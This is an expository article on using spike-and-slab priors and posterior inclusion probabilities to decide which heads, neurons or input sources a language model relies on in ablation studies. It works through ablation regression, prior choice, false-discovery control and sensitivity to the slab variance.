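# Spike-and-slab inclusion probabilities as a test of which components an AI model relies on

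## What does it mean to say that a model relies on a component?

A spike-and-slab prior is a Bayesian tool for working out which of many candidate variables affect an outcome. Under this prior, each candidate's effect comes from either the spike, which sits at zero or tightly around it, or the slab, a wide distribution that describes how large an effect is likely to be if there is one. Combining the prior with data gives each candidate a posterior inclusion probability (PIP), the probability that its effect came from the slab. Statisticians have used the method since the 1990s, mostly to choose predictors for linear regressions. *Sparsity by Default* (2026), a paper on variable selection, describes the PIP as a calibrated answer to the question "is this variable relevant?" and favors it over thresholding point estimates.

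Researchers who study the internals of AI models face the same kind of question. A large language model has hundreds of thousands of parts, and to explain how it adds two numbers or why it gave a certain answer, researchers have to identify the parts responsible. Few people have used inclusion probabilities for this. Most of the theory comes from regression on ordinary data, and how much of it applies to AI models is unclear.

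### The candidates

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running vector of numbers for every token. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP blocks work on one token at a time and consist of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed direction to the vector in proportion to that number. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons, in models with two to four billion parameters.

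*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that heads and neurons are both "polysemantic", meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to address this problem. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active units out of a very large number. Each unit is called an SAE latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one thing. They disagree about how useful SAEs are. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found SAE latents no better than plain neurons for locating the variables a model computes with. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*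 still called SAEs a valuable tool in June 2026.

Some candidates lie outside the network. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses "source" for a piece of the input, such as a sentence or a single token, that may have influenced the text a model generated. A training example can be a source in the same sense. Below, "component" covers neurons, heads, SAE latents and sources.

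### Switching a component off

Saying that a model relies on a component means that the model would behave differently without it. Researchers can test this directly by ablation, in which they overwrite the component's value, run the model, and compare its output with that of the intact model. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) set five attention heads of Qwen-2.5-7B to zero. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by about 60 points, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by one.

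Testing a model "without" a head or a neuron is difficult because neither can simply be switched off. Later layers always receive some value from it, so the researcher has to choose a replacement. The usual choices are zero (zero ablation), the component's average value (mean ablation), and its value on another randomly chosen input (resampling). Suppose a neuron's activation varies between 3.5 and 4.5 depending on the input, with an average of 4. Mean ablation removes only this variation, while zero ablation also removes the constant 4, which later layers may depend on as a fixed offset. Resampling keeps the value realistic but gives later layers information about the wrong text. If the variation is irrelevant to the task, the same neuron can show no effect under mean ablation and a large one under zero ablation.

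How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under each in several language models. The two losses were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999) in most of the models, where average activations are close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often well away from zero.

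Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain the disagreement by splitting the damage into deletion, which is the loss of information that the component carried about the input, and spoofing, which is the harm that the replacement value does by passing misleading information to later layers. Any constant deletes all of the component's information about the input, so Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage and count any extra damage from another such replacement as spoofing. On a name-completion task in GPT-2-small, the damage under this best constant was, for the median component, 11 percent of the damage under zero ablation, 33 percent of that under mean ablation and 18 percent of that under resampling. This is only one task in one small model, but most of what zero ablation measured there was spoofing. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing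 and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, make the same point in a remark headed "Ablation is not removal".

The replacement value matters even more when a researcher reverses the test by keeping a few components and overwriting the rest. Oskin (2026) ran both tests in *Through the Looking Glass*, using the components that a tracing method had picked out for each prediction. Overwriting these components changed the prediction in 81 percent of cases with zero, 74 percent with the mean and 75 percent with resampling. Keeping only these components preserved the prediction in 33 percent of cases with zero, 5 percent with the mean and 3 percent with resampling. Claims that components are necessary therefore seem fairly robust to the choice of replacement, but claims that they are sufficient are not.

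Even with a fixed replacement, a component's effect can vary between inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact effects in GPT-2-small one input at a time. The effects varied so much between inputs from the same task that they treat a component's effect as a random variable and estimate its average over inputs. Sources are easier to test in one respect, since a researcher can delete a sentence from the prompt, though the remaining text may read oddly.

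### From ablations to coefficients

Ablating components one at a time costs a run for each and reveals nothing about how they act in combination. Ablation regression switches off many at once. Give each of the $N$ components a switch $m_j$, equal to 1 if the component is on and 0 if it is ablated. Draw a random setting of all the switches, called a mask; run the model under it; record a number $y$, such as the log-odds of a correct answer. After doing this for many masks, fit

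$$y \approx b + w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_N m_N$$

by least squares, which means choosing $b$ and the coefficients $w_j$ to make the squared errors as small as possible in total. The coefficient $w_j$ estimates how much the output rises when component $j$ is on, averaged over the random states of the others.

Take an invented case with three components, few enough to run all eight masks:

| A | B | C | Output |
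|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 6.3 |
| on | on | off | 5.8 |
| on | off | on | 5.2 |
| on | off | off | 5.1 |
| off | on | on | 3.1 |
| off | on | off | 2.8 |
| off | off | on | 1.8 |
| off | off | off | 1.9 |

Because the masks are balanced, each component's least-squares coefficient is the average output with it on minus the average with it off. The output averages 5.6 with A on and 2.4 with A off, so A's coefficient is 3.2. The same subtraction gives 1.0 for B and 0.2 for C, and the intercept $b$ is 1.8. Each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.12. A and B clearly affect the output, but C's coefficient is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, which noise alone could easily produce.

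Noise is a slightly odd word here, because a network normally returns the same output for a fixed input and mask. Part of the noise comes from which inputs the researcher happened to use. The rest comes from interactions, which are joint effects that a plain sum cannot express. Bair and colleagues explicitly assign interactions between heads to the error term.

Shah and colleagues fitted such regressions to image classifiers, using 50,000 random ablations for a network of 2,306 components and 200,000 for one of 82,944. Each ablation switched off 5 or 10 percent of the components. The regressions predicted the results of new ablations well, even though they leave out nonlinear effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same method for sources, and ContextCite is the best-known example.

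Those budgets leave more runs than coefficients. Bair and colleagues had 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and ran only 100 to 300 masks, and with fewer equations than unknowns least squares has infinitely many solutions. They used the lasso, which adds a penalty on the total size of the coefficients:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i - b - \sum_j w_j m_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

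Here $M$ is the number of masks, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty on each coefficient. The lasso sets a coefficient to exactly zero if it would improve the fit by less than the penalty it adds. In the three-component case, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by $4\lambda$, stopping if it reaches zero. With $\lambda = 0.02$, C's coefficient is 0.12. With $\lambda = 0.1$, C's is exactly zero, and B's has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.6. The lasso does give a yes or no for each component, but for C the answer depends on the analyst's choice of $\lambda$.

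### Why a ranked list is not enough

Researchers often need a yes-or-no answer about whether a model relies on a component. Their work usually produces a circuit, a small set of components responsible for a behaviour, and each component is either included or not. Someone who wants to edit a capability out of a model must also decide which heads to change. The need is clearest for negative findings, because it is useful to know that an answer did not depend on a particular document, and a ranking of documents by importance does not provide that information.

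Overwriting almost any neuron in a trained network changes the output at least slightly, so it makes little sense to test whether a component's effect is exactly zero. A more useful test is whether the effect can be distinguished from noise, or is large enough to matter.

Researchers commonly score the components, rank them and keep those above a cutoff. Mueller and colleagues note that the cutoff is a hyperparameter, a setting the analyst picks. Their benchmark avoids this choice by averaging performance over circuits of many sizes, which is sensible for comparing methods but doesn't help determine whether a model relies on a particular head. Bair and colleagues kept five heads, deliberately too many, to allow for error. Two of them accounted for a 35 percent drop in mathematics performance, compared with about 41 percent for all five. Li and Subramani tried cutoffs from the top 1 percent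 of scores to the top 30 percent. They also scored the same components with two standard methods and found a rank correlation of only 0.36. With the cutoff at 10 percent, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared less than a quarter of their combined components. This was less overlap than one method's circuits had across two different tasks.

A cutoff also magnifies small errors, because a slight change in a component's score can move it from one side of the cutoff to the other. Méloux and colleagues give this as one reason circuits are unstable, and add that researchers seldom report circuits with any measure of uncertainty. *CIRCUS* (2026) responds by pruning one graph of scores under many settings and recording how often each connection survives. This frequency lies between 0 and 1 and looks like an inclusion probability, but it measures sensitivity to the analyst's settings.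 A connection could survive every setting because of an error in the underlying scores.

The number of components makes the problem worse, because a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of idle neurons would flag about 17,500 in a model with 350,000 idle neurons. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, therefore invites statisticians to apply multiple-testing methods to circuit validation, and sparse regression and Bayesian structure learning to circuit discovery.

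### Bayes' rule, applied in two ways

Bayes' rule says how to revise the probability of a hypothesis in the light of data. For two rival hypotheses, $H_1$ (the component has an effect) and $H_0$ (it has none), and data $D$, it reads

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_0 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_0)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)}$$

The last fraction is the prior odds, or how many times as probable $H_1$ was as $H_0$ before seeing the data. The middle fraction is the Bayes factor, or how many times as probable the data are under $H_1$ as under $H_0$. Their product is the posterior odds. *Which Text Matters* (2026), which selects terms from central bank texts, gives every term a prior probability of one half, so the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor.

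Prior odds of 1 to 1 are too high for a component of a network. If component C has a Bayes factor of 3, those odds give it a posterior probability of 0.75. But if C is one of 1,024 heads of which about five matter, its prior odds are 5 to 1,019 and its posterior probability is about 0.015. C would then need a Bayes factor above 200 for its posterior probability to exceed one half.

Researchers can apply Bayes' rule to the on-or-off question in two ways, and the resulting probabilities mean different things. One way treats the masks as the hypotheses and computes a mask posterior, the probability that the model was running under each mask given that it still answered correctly. The Bayesian ablation study of Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) makes every mask equally probable at the start and weights each by the odds of a correct answer. With the same choices in the three-component case,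 if the outputs are treated as log-odds and the fitted sum as exact, component $j$ is on with probability $1/(1+e^{-w_j})$, which is 0.96 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.55 for C. A useless component has probability 0.5. This method has no slab because it uses no prior on effect size.

The other form keeps the regression and takes $w_C = 0$ and $w_C \neq 0$ as its hypotheses. The probability then expresses how sure one can be that C does anything at all. If C's true coefficient is 0.2, further ablations shrink the standard error and push its PIP towards 1, whereas C's probability in the mask posterior stays near 0.55 however many masks the researcher runs, because switching on C helps only a little. The two forms also differ on harmful components. A harmful component gets a mask probability below one half, but in the regression it has a negative coefficient and its PIP can be as high as that of any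 helpful component. Such components evidently exist, since Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed a handful of heads in a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 40.0 to 53.3 percent.

Unlike the mask posterior, the regression form needs a slab, which is a prior distribution over the size of C's effect if it has one. The slab might put most of its probability on small effects of around 0.2, or allow anything up to 10. Without it, we can't calculate how probable the eight outputs are if C has an effect, so the Bayes factor is undefined.

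## How does a spike-and-slab prior produce an inclusion probability?

A spike-and-slab prior fills this gap. Write $\beta_j$ for component $j$'s coefficient in the ablation regression and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise. As is usual in statistics, let $N$ now be the number of runs and $d$ the number of components. Each component also gets an inclusion indicator $\gamma_j$, which equals 1 if its effect comes from the slab and 0 if it comes from the spike. In the form that Vannucci reviews in *Discrete Spike-and-Slab Priors* (2022), the prior is

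$$P(\gamma_j = 1) = \omega, \qquad \beta_j = 0 \ \text{ if } \gamma_j = 0, \qquad \beta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, c\,\sigma^2) \ \text{ if } \gamma_j = 1.$$

Here $\omega$ is the prior inclusion probability and $c$ is the slab variance in units of the noise variance. Someone who sets $c = 1$ expects a real effect to be about as large as the noise in a single run. The PIP is the posterior probability that $\gamma_j = 1$.

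### Where the prior came from

Ishwaran, Kogalur and Rao (2010), in *spikeslab*, credit Mitchell and Beauchamp with coining the name "spike and slab" in 1988. The slab was then a flat, uniform distribution, and the spike was a lump of probability at exactly zero, now known as a Dirac spike. Ishwaran and Rao (2005), in *Spike and slab variable selection*, trace the method back to work by Lempers in 1971.

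In 1993 George and McCulloch replaced both parts with normal distributions centered on zero, a very narrow one for the spike and a wide one for the slab. An effect drawn from this continuous spike is tiny but not exactly zero. Ishwaran and Rao objected that the user has to pick both widths as well as $\omega$, and that bad choices lead to selecting far too many or far too few variables. Their own prior gives each coefficient's variance a continuous distribution with two peaks, and lets $\omega$ be anything from 0 to 1. They had used such priors on gene data with around 60,000 candidates, selecting genes by each coefficient's posterior mean rather than its PIP.

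The Dirac spike is still the reference point. The review *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* (2020) reports that statisticians often call it "theoretically ideal", although it requires a lot of computation when there are many candidates.

### The calculation for one component

The PIP has a simple formula if the noise variance is known and the design is orthogonal, meaning that the columns of switches are uncorrelated. Balanced masks guarantee orthogonality. The least-squares estimate $\hat\beta_j$ then contains all the information in the data about $\beta_j$, and the formula does not involve the other components.

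Let $s^2$ be the variance of component $j$'s column of switches. The estimate scatters around the true coefficient with variance $\sigma^2/(N s^2)$. If the component has no effect, the estimate is therefore a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and that variance. If the component has an effect from the slab, the estimate still has mean zero, because the slab treats positive and negative effects alike, but its variance is larger by $c\sigma^2$. Define

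$$z^2 = \frac{N s^2 \hat\beta_j^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad x = N s^2 c.$$

The first quantity is the squared distance of the estimate from zero, in standard errors. The second is the slab variance divided by the variance of the estimate, so the slab hypothesis predicts a variance $1 + x$ times as large as the spike hypothesis does. Dividing one normal density by the other gives the Bayes factor, and adding the logarithm of the prior odds gives

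$$\log \frac{\text{PIP}}{1 - \text{PIP}} = \log\frac{\omega}{1-\omega} + \frac{1}{2}\left[\, z^2\,\frac{x}{1+x} \;-\; \log(1+x) \right].$$

Malsiner-Walli and Wagner (2018), in *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection*, derive the same result in more steps. They interpret the first term in the bracket as the signal, which grows with the number of runs and the square of the estimated effect. The second term is a penalty, because the slab hypothesis spreads probability over a wide range of possible estimates and so gives less to estimates near zero than the spike hypothesis does. The penalty grows with the slab variance, so the choice of $c$ can change the conclusion.

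This example has 200 ablations, $\sigma = 1$, $c = 1$ and standardized columns, so $s^2 = 1$. Then $x = 200$ and the penalty is $\log 201 \approx 5.30$. Standardizing divides each column by its standard deviation, which is one half for a component that is on in half the runs, so a standardized effect of 0.2 means that switching the component on raises the output by 0.4. An estimate of 0.2 gives $z^2 = 8$ and a signal of 7.96. Half the difference between the signal and the penalty is 1.33, so the Bayes factor is $e^{1.33} \approx 3.8$, and with $\omega = 1/2$ the PIP is about 0.79. An estimate of zero gives a signal of zero and a PIP of about 0.07.

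| Estimate | Standard errors from zero | Bayes factor | PIP, $\omega = 0.5$ | PIP, $\omega = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 550 | 0.998 | 0.97 |

Evidence for an effect builds up much faster than evidence against one. The signal term is proportional to $N$, so when an effect is real, the Bayes factor in its favor grows exponentially with the number of runs. If the estimate is zero, the Bayes factor is $1/\sqrt{1+x}$, which shrinks only with the square root of $N$. Getting the PIP of such a component down to 0.01 from even prior odds takes about 9,800 runs.

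The PIP is also noisy. If the true effect is 0.2, the estimate from 200 runs has a standard error of 0.07. The PIP is 0.27 if that estimate is one standard error too low and 0.99 if it is one standard error too high. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner saw this in simulations with 200 observations and 21 predictors, whose true effects ranged from 0 to 0.4. The PIPs lay close to the theoretical curve when plotted against the estimated effects, but scattered widely when plotted against the true ones. With only 40 observations and nine predictors, the same prior gave a PIP above one half to effects of 0.2 in about 26 percent of data sets, to effects of zero in 11 to 13 percent, and to effects of 2 in all of them. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner list poor separation of weak effects from absent ones as a drawback of all the priors they tried.

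The formula also settles the case of component C, whose coefficient of 0.2 from eight runs could have been noise. The noise variance there was about 0.03, and an on-off switch in balanced masks has $s^2 = 1/4$. Suppose the slab has a standard deviation of 1, which suits effects like those of A (3.2) and B (1.0). The Bayes factor for C is then 0.45, so the data slightly favor the hypothesis that C does nothing, and even prior odds lead to a PIP of 0.31. A and B have PIPs indistinguishable from 1. (Treating the noise variance as known is generous with so few runs.)

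### What "excluded" means

With a Dirac spike, a low PIP means that the effect may well be exactly zero, though almost no component in a trained network has an effect of exactly zero. George and McCulloch (1997), in *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection*, point out that with enough data, a model with a Dirac spike will include any nonzero effect, however small. In the setting of the table, a component whose estimated effect stays at 0.05 has a PIP of 0.08 after 200 runs, which passes one half after about 3,200 and reaches 0.9996 after 10,000, even though the component has become no more important.

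A continuous spike changes the hypothesis. "Excluded" now means that the effect is small enough to ignore, and the researcher decides what counts as small. George and McCulloch recommend starting from a "threshold of practical significance", $\delta$, and choosing the variances of the spike and the slab, $v_0$ and $v_1$, so that the two densities cross at $\pm\delta$:

$$\delta^2 = \frac{\log(v_1/v_0)}{1/v_0 - 1/v_1}.$$

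The densities of a spike with a standard deviation of 0.04 and a slab with a standard deviation of 1 cross at about 0.1. If $\omega = 1/2$, then even with unlimited data, a component whose true effect is exactly at the crossing point has a PIP of one half. The PIP is only 0.08 for a true effect of 0.05 and very close to 1 for a true effect of 0.2.

A Dirac spike thus tests whether a component's effect stands out from the noise, while a continuous spike tests whether the effect is large enough to matter. The second question seems closer to what people mean by reliance, but answering it requires choosing a threshold in units of the model's output. The distinction mostly disappears when the continuous spike is extremely narrow. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner gave the slab 10,000 times the variance of the spike, so the two densities cross at 0.03. With independent predictors, their continuous and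 Dirac spikes misclassified weak and absent effects at almost the same rate, 42 to 43 percent.

### Many components at once

Each setting of the indicators defines a model, which is a particular set of components with nonzero effects. With $d$ components there are $2^d$ models. Bayes' rule gives each one a posterior probability. Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal predictive model selection*, define the PIP of a component as the total posterior probability of the models that contain it:

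$$\text{PIP}_j = \sum_{\text{models containing } j} P(\text{model} \mid \text{data}).$$

In the three-component case, nearly all the probability falls on two of the eight models. The model with only A and B has 0.69 and the model with all three has 0.31, so C's PIP is 0.31.

If the design is orthogonal, the noise is known and $\omega$ is fixed, the sum reduces to the formula for one component, applied $d$ times. An orthogonal design needs more runs than components, so a few hundred masks are too few for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Without all three conditions, the sum has to be computed in full or approximated. For these heads it has about $10^{308}$ terms, so researchers estimate it by sampling.

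### How many components matter?

The last column of the table shows how much the PIP depends on $\omega$. An estimate of 0.2 has a PIP of 0.79 if half of all components matter and 0.17 if one in twenty does. Scott and Berger (2010) explain in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* why setting $\omega$ to one half is not neutral. For 1,024 heads, it assumes that the number with real effects is almost certainly close to 512, give or take a few multiples of 16. It also doesn't correct for multiplicity, the tendency of false positives to accumulate as candidates are added. The Bayes factor penalizes complexity, but its penalty for a given component does not depend on how many others the researcher tested.

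Their remedy is to treat $\omega$ as unknown and give it its own prior, usually a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. If $k$ of the $d$ components were known to have effects, a Beta($a$, $b$) prior on $\omega$ would become Beta($a + k$, $b + d - k$). Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), five real effects among 1,024 heads would lower the expected value of $\omega$ to 6/1,026, or about 0.006. In practice $k$ is uncertain too, and the analysis averages over it. Many estimated effects near zero therefore lower the inclusion probability of every other component, and many strong effects raise it.

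Averaging over a uniform $\omega$ gives a model with $k$ components the prior probability

$$P(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{d+1}\binom{d}{k}^{-1}.$$

All model sizes are equally probable, and models of the same size share that size's probability equally. Any single component still has a prior inclusion probability of one half, but the indicators are no longer independent. The prior odds against a given one-component model, compared with the empty model, are $d$ to 1, so 30 to 1 for 30 candidates and 60 to 1 for 60. The odds against adding another component fall as the model grows. With 100 candidates and five already in the model, the odds against a given sixth are 95 to 6, or about 16 to 1. Someone who knew in advance that $\omega$ was 0.05 would use 19 to 1.

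Scott and Berger tested this on simulated data with ten real effects and up to 90 pure noise variables. With $\omega$ fixed at one half, the number of noise variables whose PIP exceeded one half rose from 0 to 10 as they added more. With a uniform prior on $\omega$, that number never exceeded 1, and it was 0 in the largest test. But in that largest test, they found only four of the ten real effects with the uniform prior, compared with seven with $\omega$ fixed. A real effect of 0.41 had a PIP of 0.99 with $\omega$ fixed and 0.22 with the uniform prior.

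A researcher who expects few real effects can include that expectation in the prior on $\omega$. The software paper *BayesVarSel* (2016) uses a Beta(1, $b$) prior and sets $b$ from the expected number of included variables. For five heads out of 1,024, $b$ is about 204. Another common shortcut, empirical Bayes, picks the single value of $\omega$ under which the data are most probable. Scott and Berger prove that this method fails if the empty model explains the data even slightly better than every other model, because the estimate of $\omega$ is then exactly zero, and so is every PIP.

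Each component can have its own $\omega$. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (Skinner, Guo and Li, 2026) uses a language model to grade each candidate variable's likely relevance from its description, then raises or lowers that variable's prior inclusion probability based on the grade. Another parameter can remove the grades' influence if they conflict with the data. In simulations with 1,000 variables, of which 20 had real effects, accurate grades helped a great deal and random ones did almost no harm. For heads or neurons, an attribution score that takes little compute might replace the language model's grade. The score would have to come from different data than the ablations, since Skinner and colleagues stress that the grader must not see the data used in the regression.

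### Why one half?

The usual rule for selecting components is to keep every one whose PIP is at least one half. Barbieri and Berger named the resulting model the median probability model. It often differs from the single most probable model, and they argued for using it to make predictions.

Suppose someone has to choose one model and use it for many future predictions, and that the cost of an error is its square. The best predictions of all come from averaging over every model, weighted by posterior probability. Under the conditions given below, this average multiplies each component's estimated coefficient $\tilde\beta_j$ by its PIP. A single model can only use the whole coefficient or none of it. Its extra loss, compared with averaging, is

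$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} q_j\, \tilde\beta_j^2\, (\ell_j - \text{PIP}_j)^2,$$

where $\ell_j$ is 1 if the model includes component $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $q_j$ measures how much the component's switch varies in future cases. Each component contributes its own term, so the best choice is to round each PIP to the nearer of 0 and 1. For a PIP of 0.79, including the component multiplies $q_j\tilde\beta_j^2$ by 0.04 and leaving it out multiplies it by 0.62.

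The result requires several conditions. The outputs must follow a linear model with normal noise, there must be more runs than components, and the switches must be uncorrelated in future cases. A component's estimated coefficient must not depend on which other components are in the model, which holds for an orthogonal design with independent normal slabs. The permitted models must include every subset of components, or at least have a suitable structure. Barbieri and Berger call their conditions "quite strong" and expect them to fail often. Ablation studies are more likely than most to meet them, because the researcher draws the masks and can balance them. But the theorem does not cover studies with fewer masks than components, like that of Bair and colleagues, or cases where components interact strongly.

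Without these guarantees, the rule may still work well. Barbieri and Berger apply it to a classic data set with 13 observations and four correlated predictors. The most probable model has two predictors and an extra loss of 8.19. The median probability model adds a third predictor and has an extra loss of 0.18, the lowest of all 16 models. They say this is typical in their experience. They also show that correlation can make the rule fail, using a case in which the best predictive model has a posterior probability of zero. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) finds that when candidates are copies of each other, the best choice depends more on the probability that at least one copy is in the model than on the PIP of any single copy.

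Even where the theorem holds, it justifies a cutoff of one half only for predicting the outputs of future ablations. Someone choosing which heads to edit may consider one kind of error worse than the other. If wrongly including a head is nine times as bad as wrongly leaving one out, the cutoff should be 0.9.

### Thresholds and false discoveries

Scientists who test many hypotheses usually try to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of their selections that are wrong. This is easy to estimate from PIPs. One minus a component's PIP is the probability that it has no effect, so summing these probabilities over the selected components gives the expected number of false discoveries. Suppose five components have PIPs of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.79 and 0.55, and all others are far below one half. The median probability model, which uses a cutoff of one half, keeps all five. The expected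 number of false discoveries among them is 0.80, or 16 percent of the selection. A researcher who wants a rate below 10 percent would keep the first four, or the first three for a rate below 5 percent. Vannucci mentions both the fixed cutoff of one half and cutoffs chosen to limit the false discovery rate. The fixed cutoff guarantees only that the expected share of errors is at most one half, though that share is usually far lower.

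One minus the PIP behaves differently from a p-value. An estimate 2.8 standard errors from zero has a p-value of about 0.005, but with even prior odds the table shows a 21 percent probability that the component has no effect. *Empirical Bayes cumulative $\ell$-value multiple testing procedure for sparse sequences* (2021) points out another difference. For components with no effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5 percent of them fall below 0.05 however many components are tested. Posterior probabilities of no effect should cluster near 1 for such components if the analysis estimates $\omega$ from the data. In the table's setting, if 95 of 100 components were idle, about two of the idle ones would pass a PIP cutoff of 0.5 with $\omega = 0.5$, and fewer than 0.1 would on average with $\omega = 0.05$. The lower $\omega$ would also reduce the chance of detecting a true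 effect of 0.2 from 70 to 30 percent.

All these calculations assume that the prior is right. *Multiple Testing with the Horseshoe* (Banerjee, Castillo and Villers, 2026) summarizes results that hold without that assumption, for effects that are fixed and mostly zero. The main result, from *On spike and slab empirical Bayes multiple testing* (2018), is that selecting components by a cutoff on the PIP drives the false discovery rate towards zero as the number of candidates grows, so the procedure is conservative. Selecting by a related quantity, the q-value, keeps the rate close to a chosen target if the real effects are strong. However, the basic setting that Banerjee and colleagues analyze gives each effect its own independent measurement. An ablation regression with overlapping components and far fewer runs than coefficients is a much harder problem.

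For negative findings, the PIPs of the components left out add up to the expected number of real effects missed. Suppose all 95 idle components in the example had estimates of exactly zero, the best possible evidence that they do nothing. Their PIPs would still add up to about six missed effects with $\omega = 0.5$, compared with about 0.35 with $\omega = 0.05$.

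## How far can the slab move the decision and the ranking?

The PIP of 0.79 for an estimated effect of 0.2 after 200 ablations was computed with a slab variance of $c = 1$, but other values are as easy to defend. A researcher who expects real effects to be about a fifth as large as the noise would set $c = 0.04$. One who has no idea of their size could set $c = 100$ or $c = 10{,}000$ to avoid ruling anything out. The table gives the PIPs under all four slabs, again with standardized columns, a noise variance of 1 and even prior odds.

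| Estimate | $c = 0.04$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 100$ | $c = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Estimate needed for a PIP of one half | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

For the estimate of 0.2, the decision goes from a fairly confident yes to a confident no as the slab widens, even though the data are the same. All four slabs keep a component with an estimate of 0.3 and drop one with an estimate of 0.1. The penalty depends on the logarithm of the slab variance, so the cutoff rises only from 0.11 to 0.27 while the variance grows 250,000-fold. The choice of slab therefore changes the decision for weak effects, here those between about 1.6 and 3.8 standard errors from zero. Almost every component in a trained network has a small effect, so many could lie in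 that range.

The slab variance works much like a significance level. Out of 1,000 idle components, about 116 would pass a PIP cutoff of one half with $c = 0.04$, 21 with $c = 1$, two with $c = 100$ and probably none with $c = 10{,}000$. Across the same values of $c$, the chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 falls from 90 percent to 70, 37 and 16 percent. A very wide slab is therefore a demanding test, although it may look like a cautious, noncommittal choice.

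Component C, whose coefficient of 0.2 came from only eight runs, is one of the weak cases. With even prior odds, its PIP is 0.58 if the slab's standard deviation is 0.2, 0.31 if it is 1, and 0.04 if it is 10.

### The most favorable slab

For a given estimate, the PIP does not simply fall as the slab widens. It first rises to a maximum, and the formula for the Bayes factor shows where. With $z^2$ for the squared distance of the estimate from zero in standard errors, and $x = Ns^2c$ as before,

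$$\frac{d}{dx}\log \text{BF} = \frac{z^2 - (1 + x)}{2(1+x)^2}.$$

This is positive while $1 + x$ is smaller than $z^2$ and negative afterwards, so the Bayes factor peaks at $1 + x = z^2$. There is a simple reason for this. The slab hypothesis predicts that $z^2$ will be $1 + x$ on average, and the most favorable slab is the one that predicts exactly the value that occurred. Substituting it into the formula gives

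$$\text{BF}_{\max} = \frac{e^{(z^2 - 1)/2}}{|z|}.$$

An estimate of 0.2 has $z^2 = 8$, so the best slab has $x = 7$ and $c = 0.035$. The Bayes factor is then 11.7 and the PIP is 0.92. No normal slab centered on zero can do better at even prior odds. Even a slab tailored to the data thus leaves an 8 percent probability that the component does nothing. (Tailoring the slab to a single estimate also uses the data twice, so 0.92 is an upper bound and not a PIP that anyone should report.)

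The ceiling is useful when real effects are rare. With a prior inclusion probability of 0.05, the PIP for an estimate of 0.2 can't exceed 0.38. A researcher who believes that fewer than about 8 percent of components matter can therefore exclude this one without choosing a slab variance. An estimate less than one standard error from zero is even easier to exclude, because its Bayes factor is below 1 at every slab variance.

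Making the slab narrower than the optimum weakens the test. As $c$ approaches zero, the slab becomes indistinguishable from the spike, the Bayes factor approaches 1, and every PIP approaches its prior value. At $c = 0.001$, an estimate of 0.2 has a PIP of 0.64 and an estimate of zero has a PIP of 0.48. For this reason, Malsiner-Walli and Wagner warn that a smaller slab variance does not help to separate weak effects from absent ones.

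On the other side of the optimum, the Bayes factor eventually falls back to 1 and then below it. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proves that every estimate more than one standard error from zero has exactly one such "flip point", which solves

$$(1 + x)\log(1 + x) = z^2 x.$$

For the estimate of 0.2, the solution is $x \approx 2{,}972$, or $c \approx 14.9$. With any slab whose standard deviation is above about 3.9 times the noise, this estimate counts as evidence against an effect.

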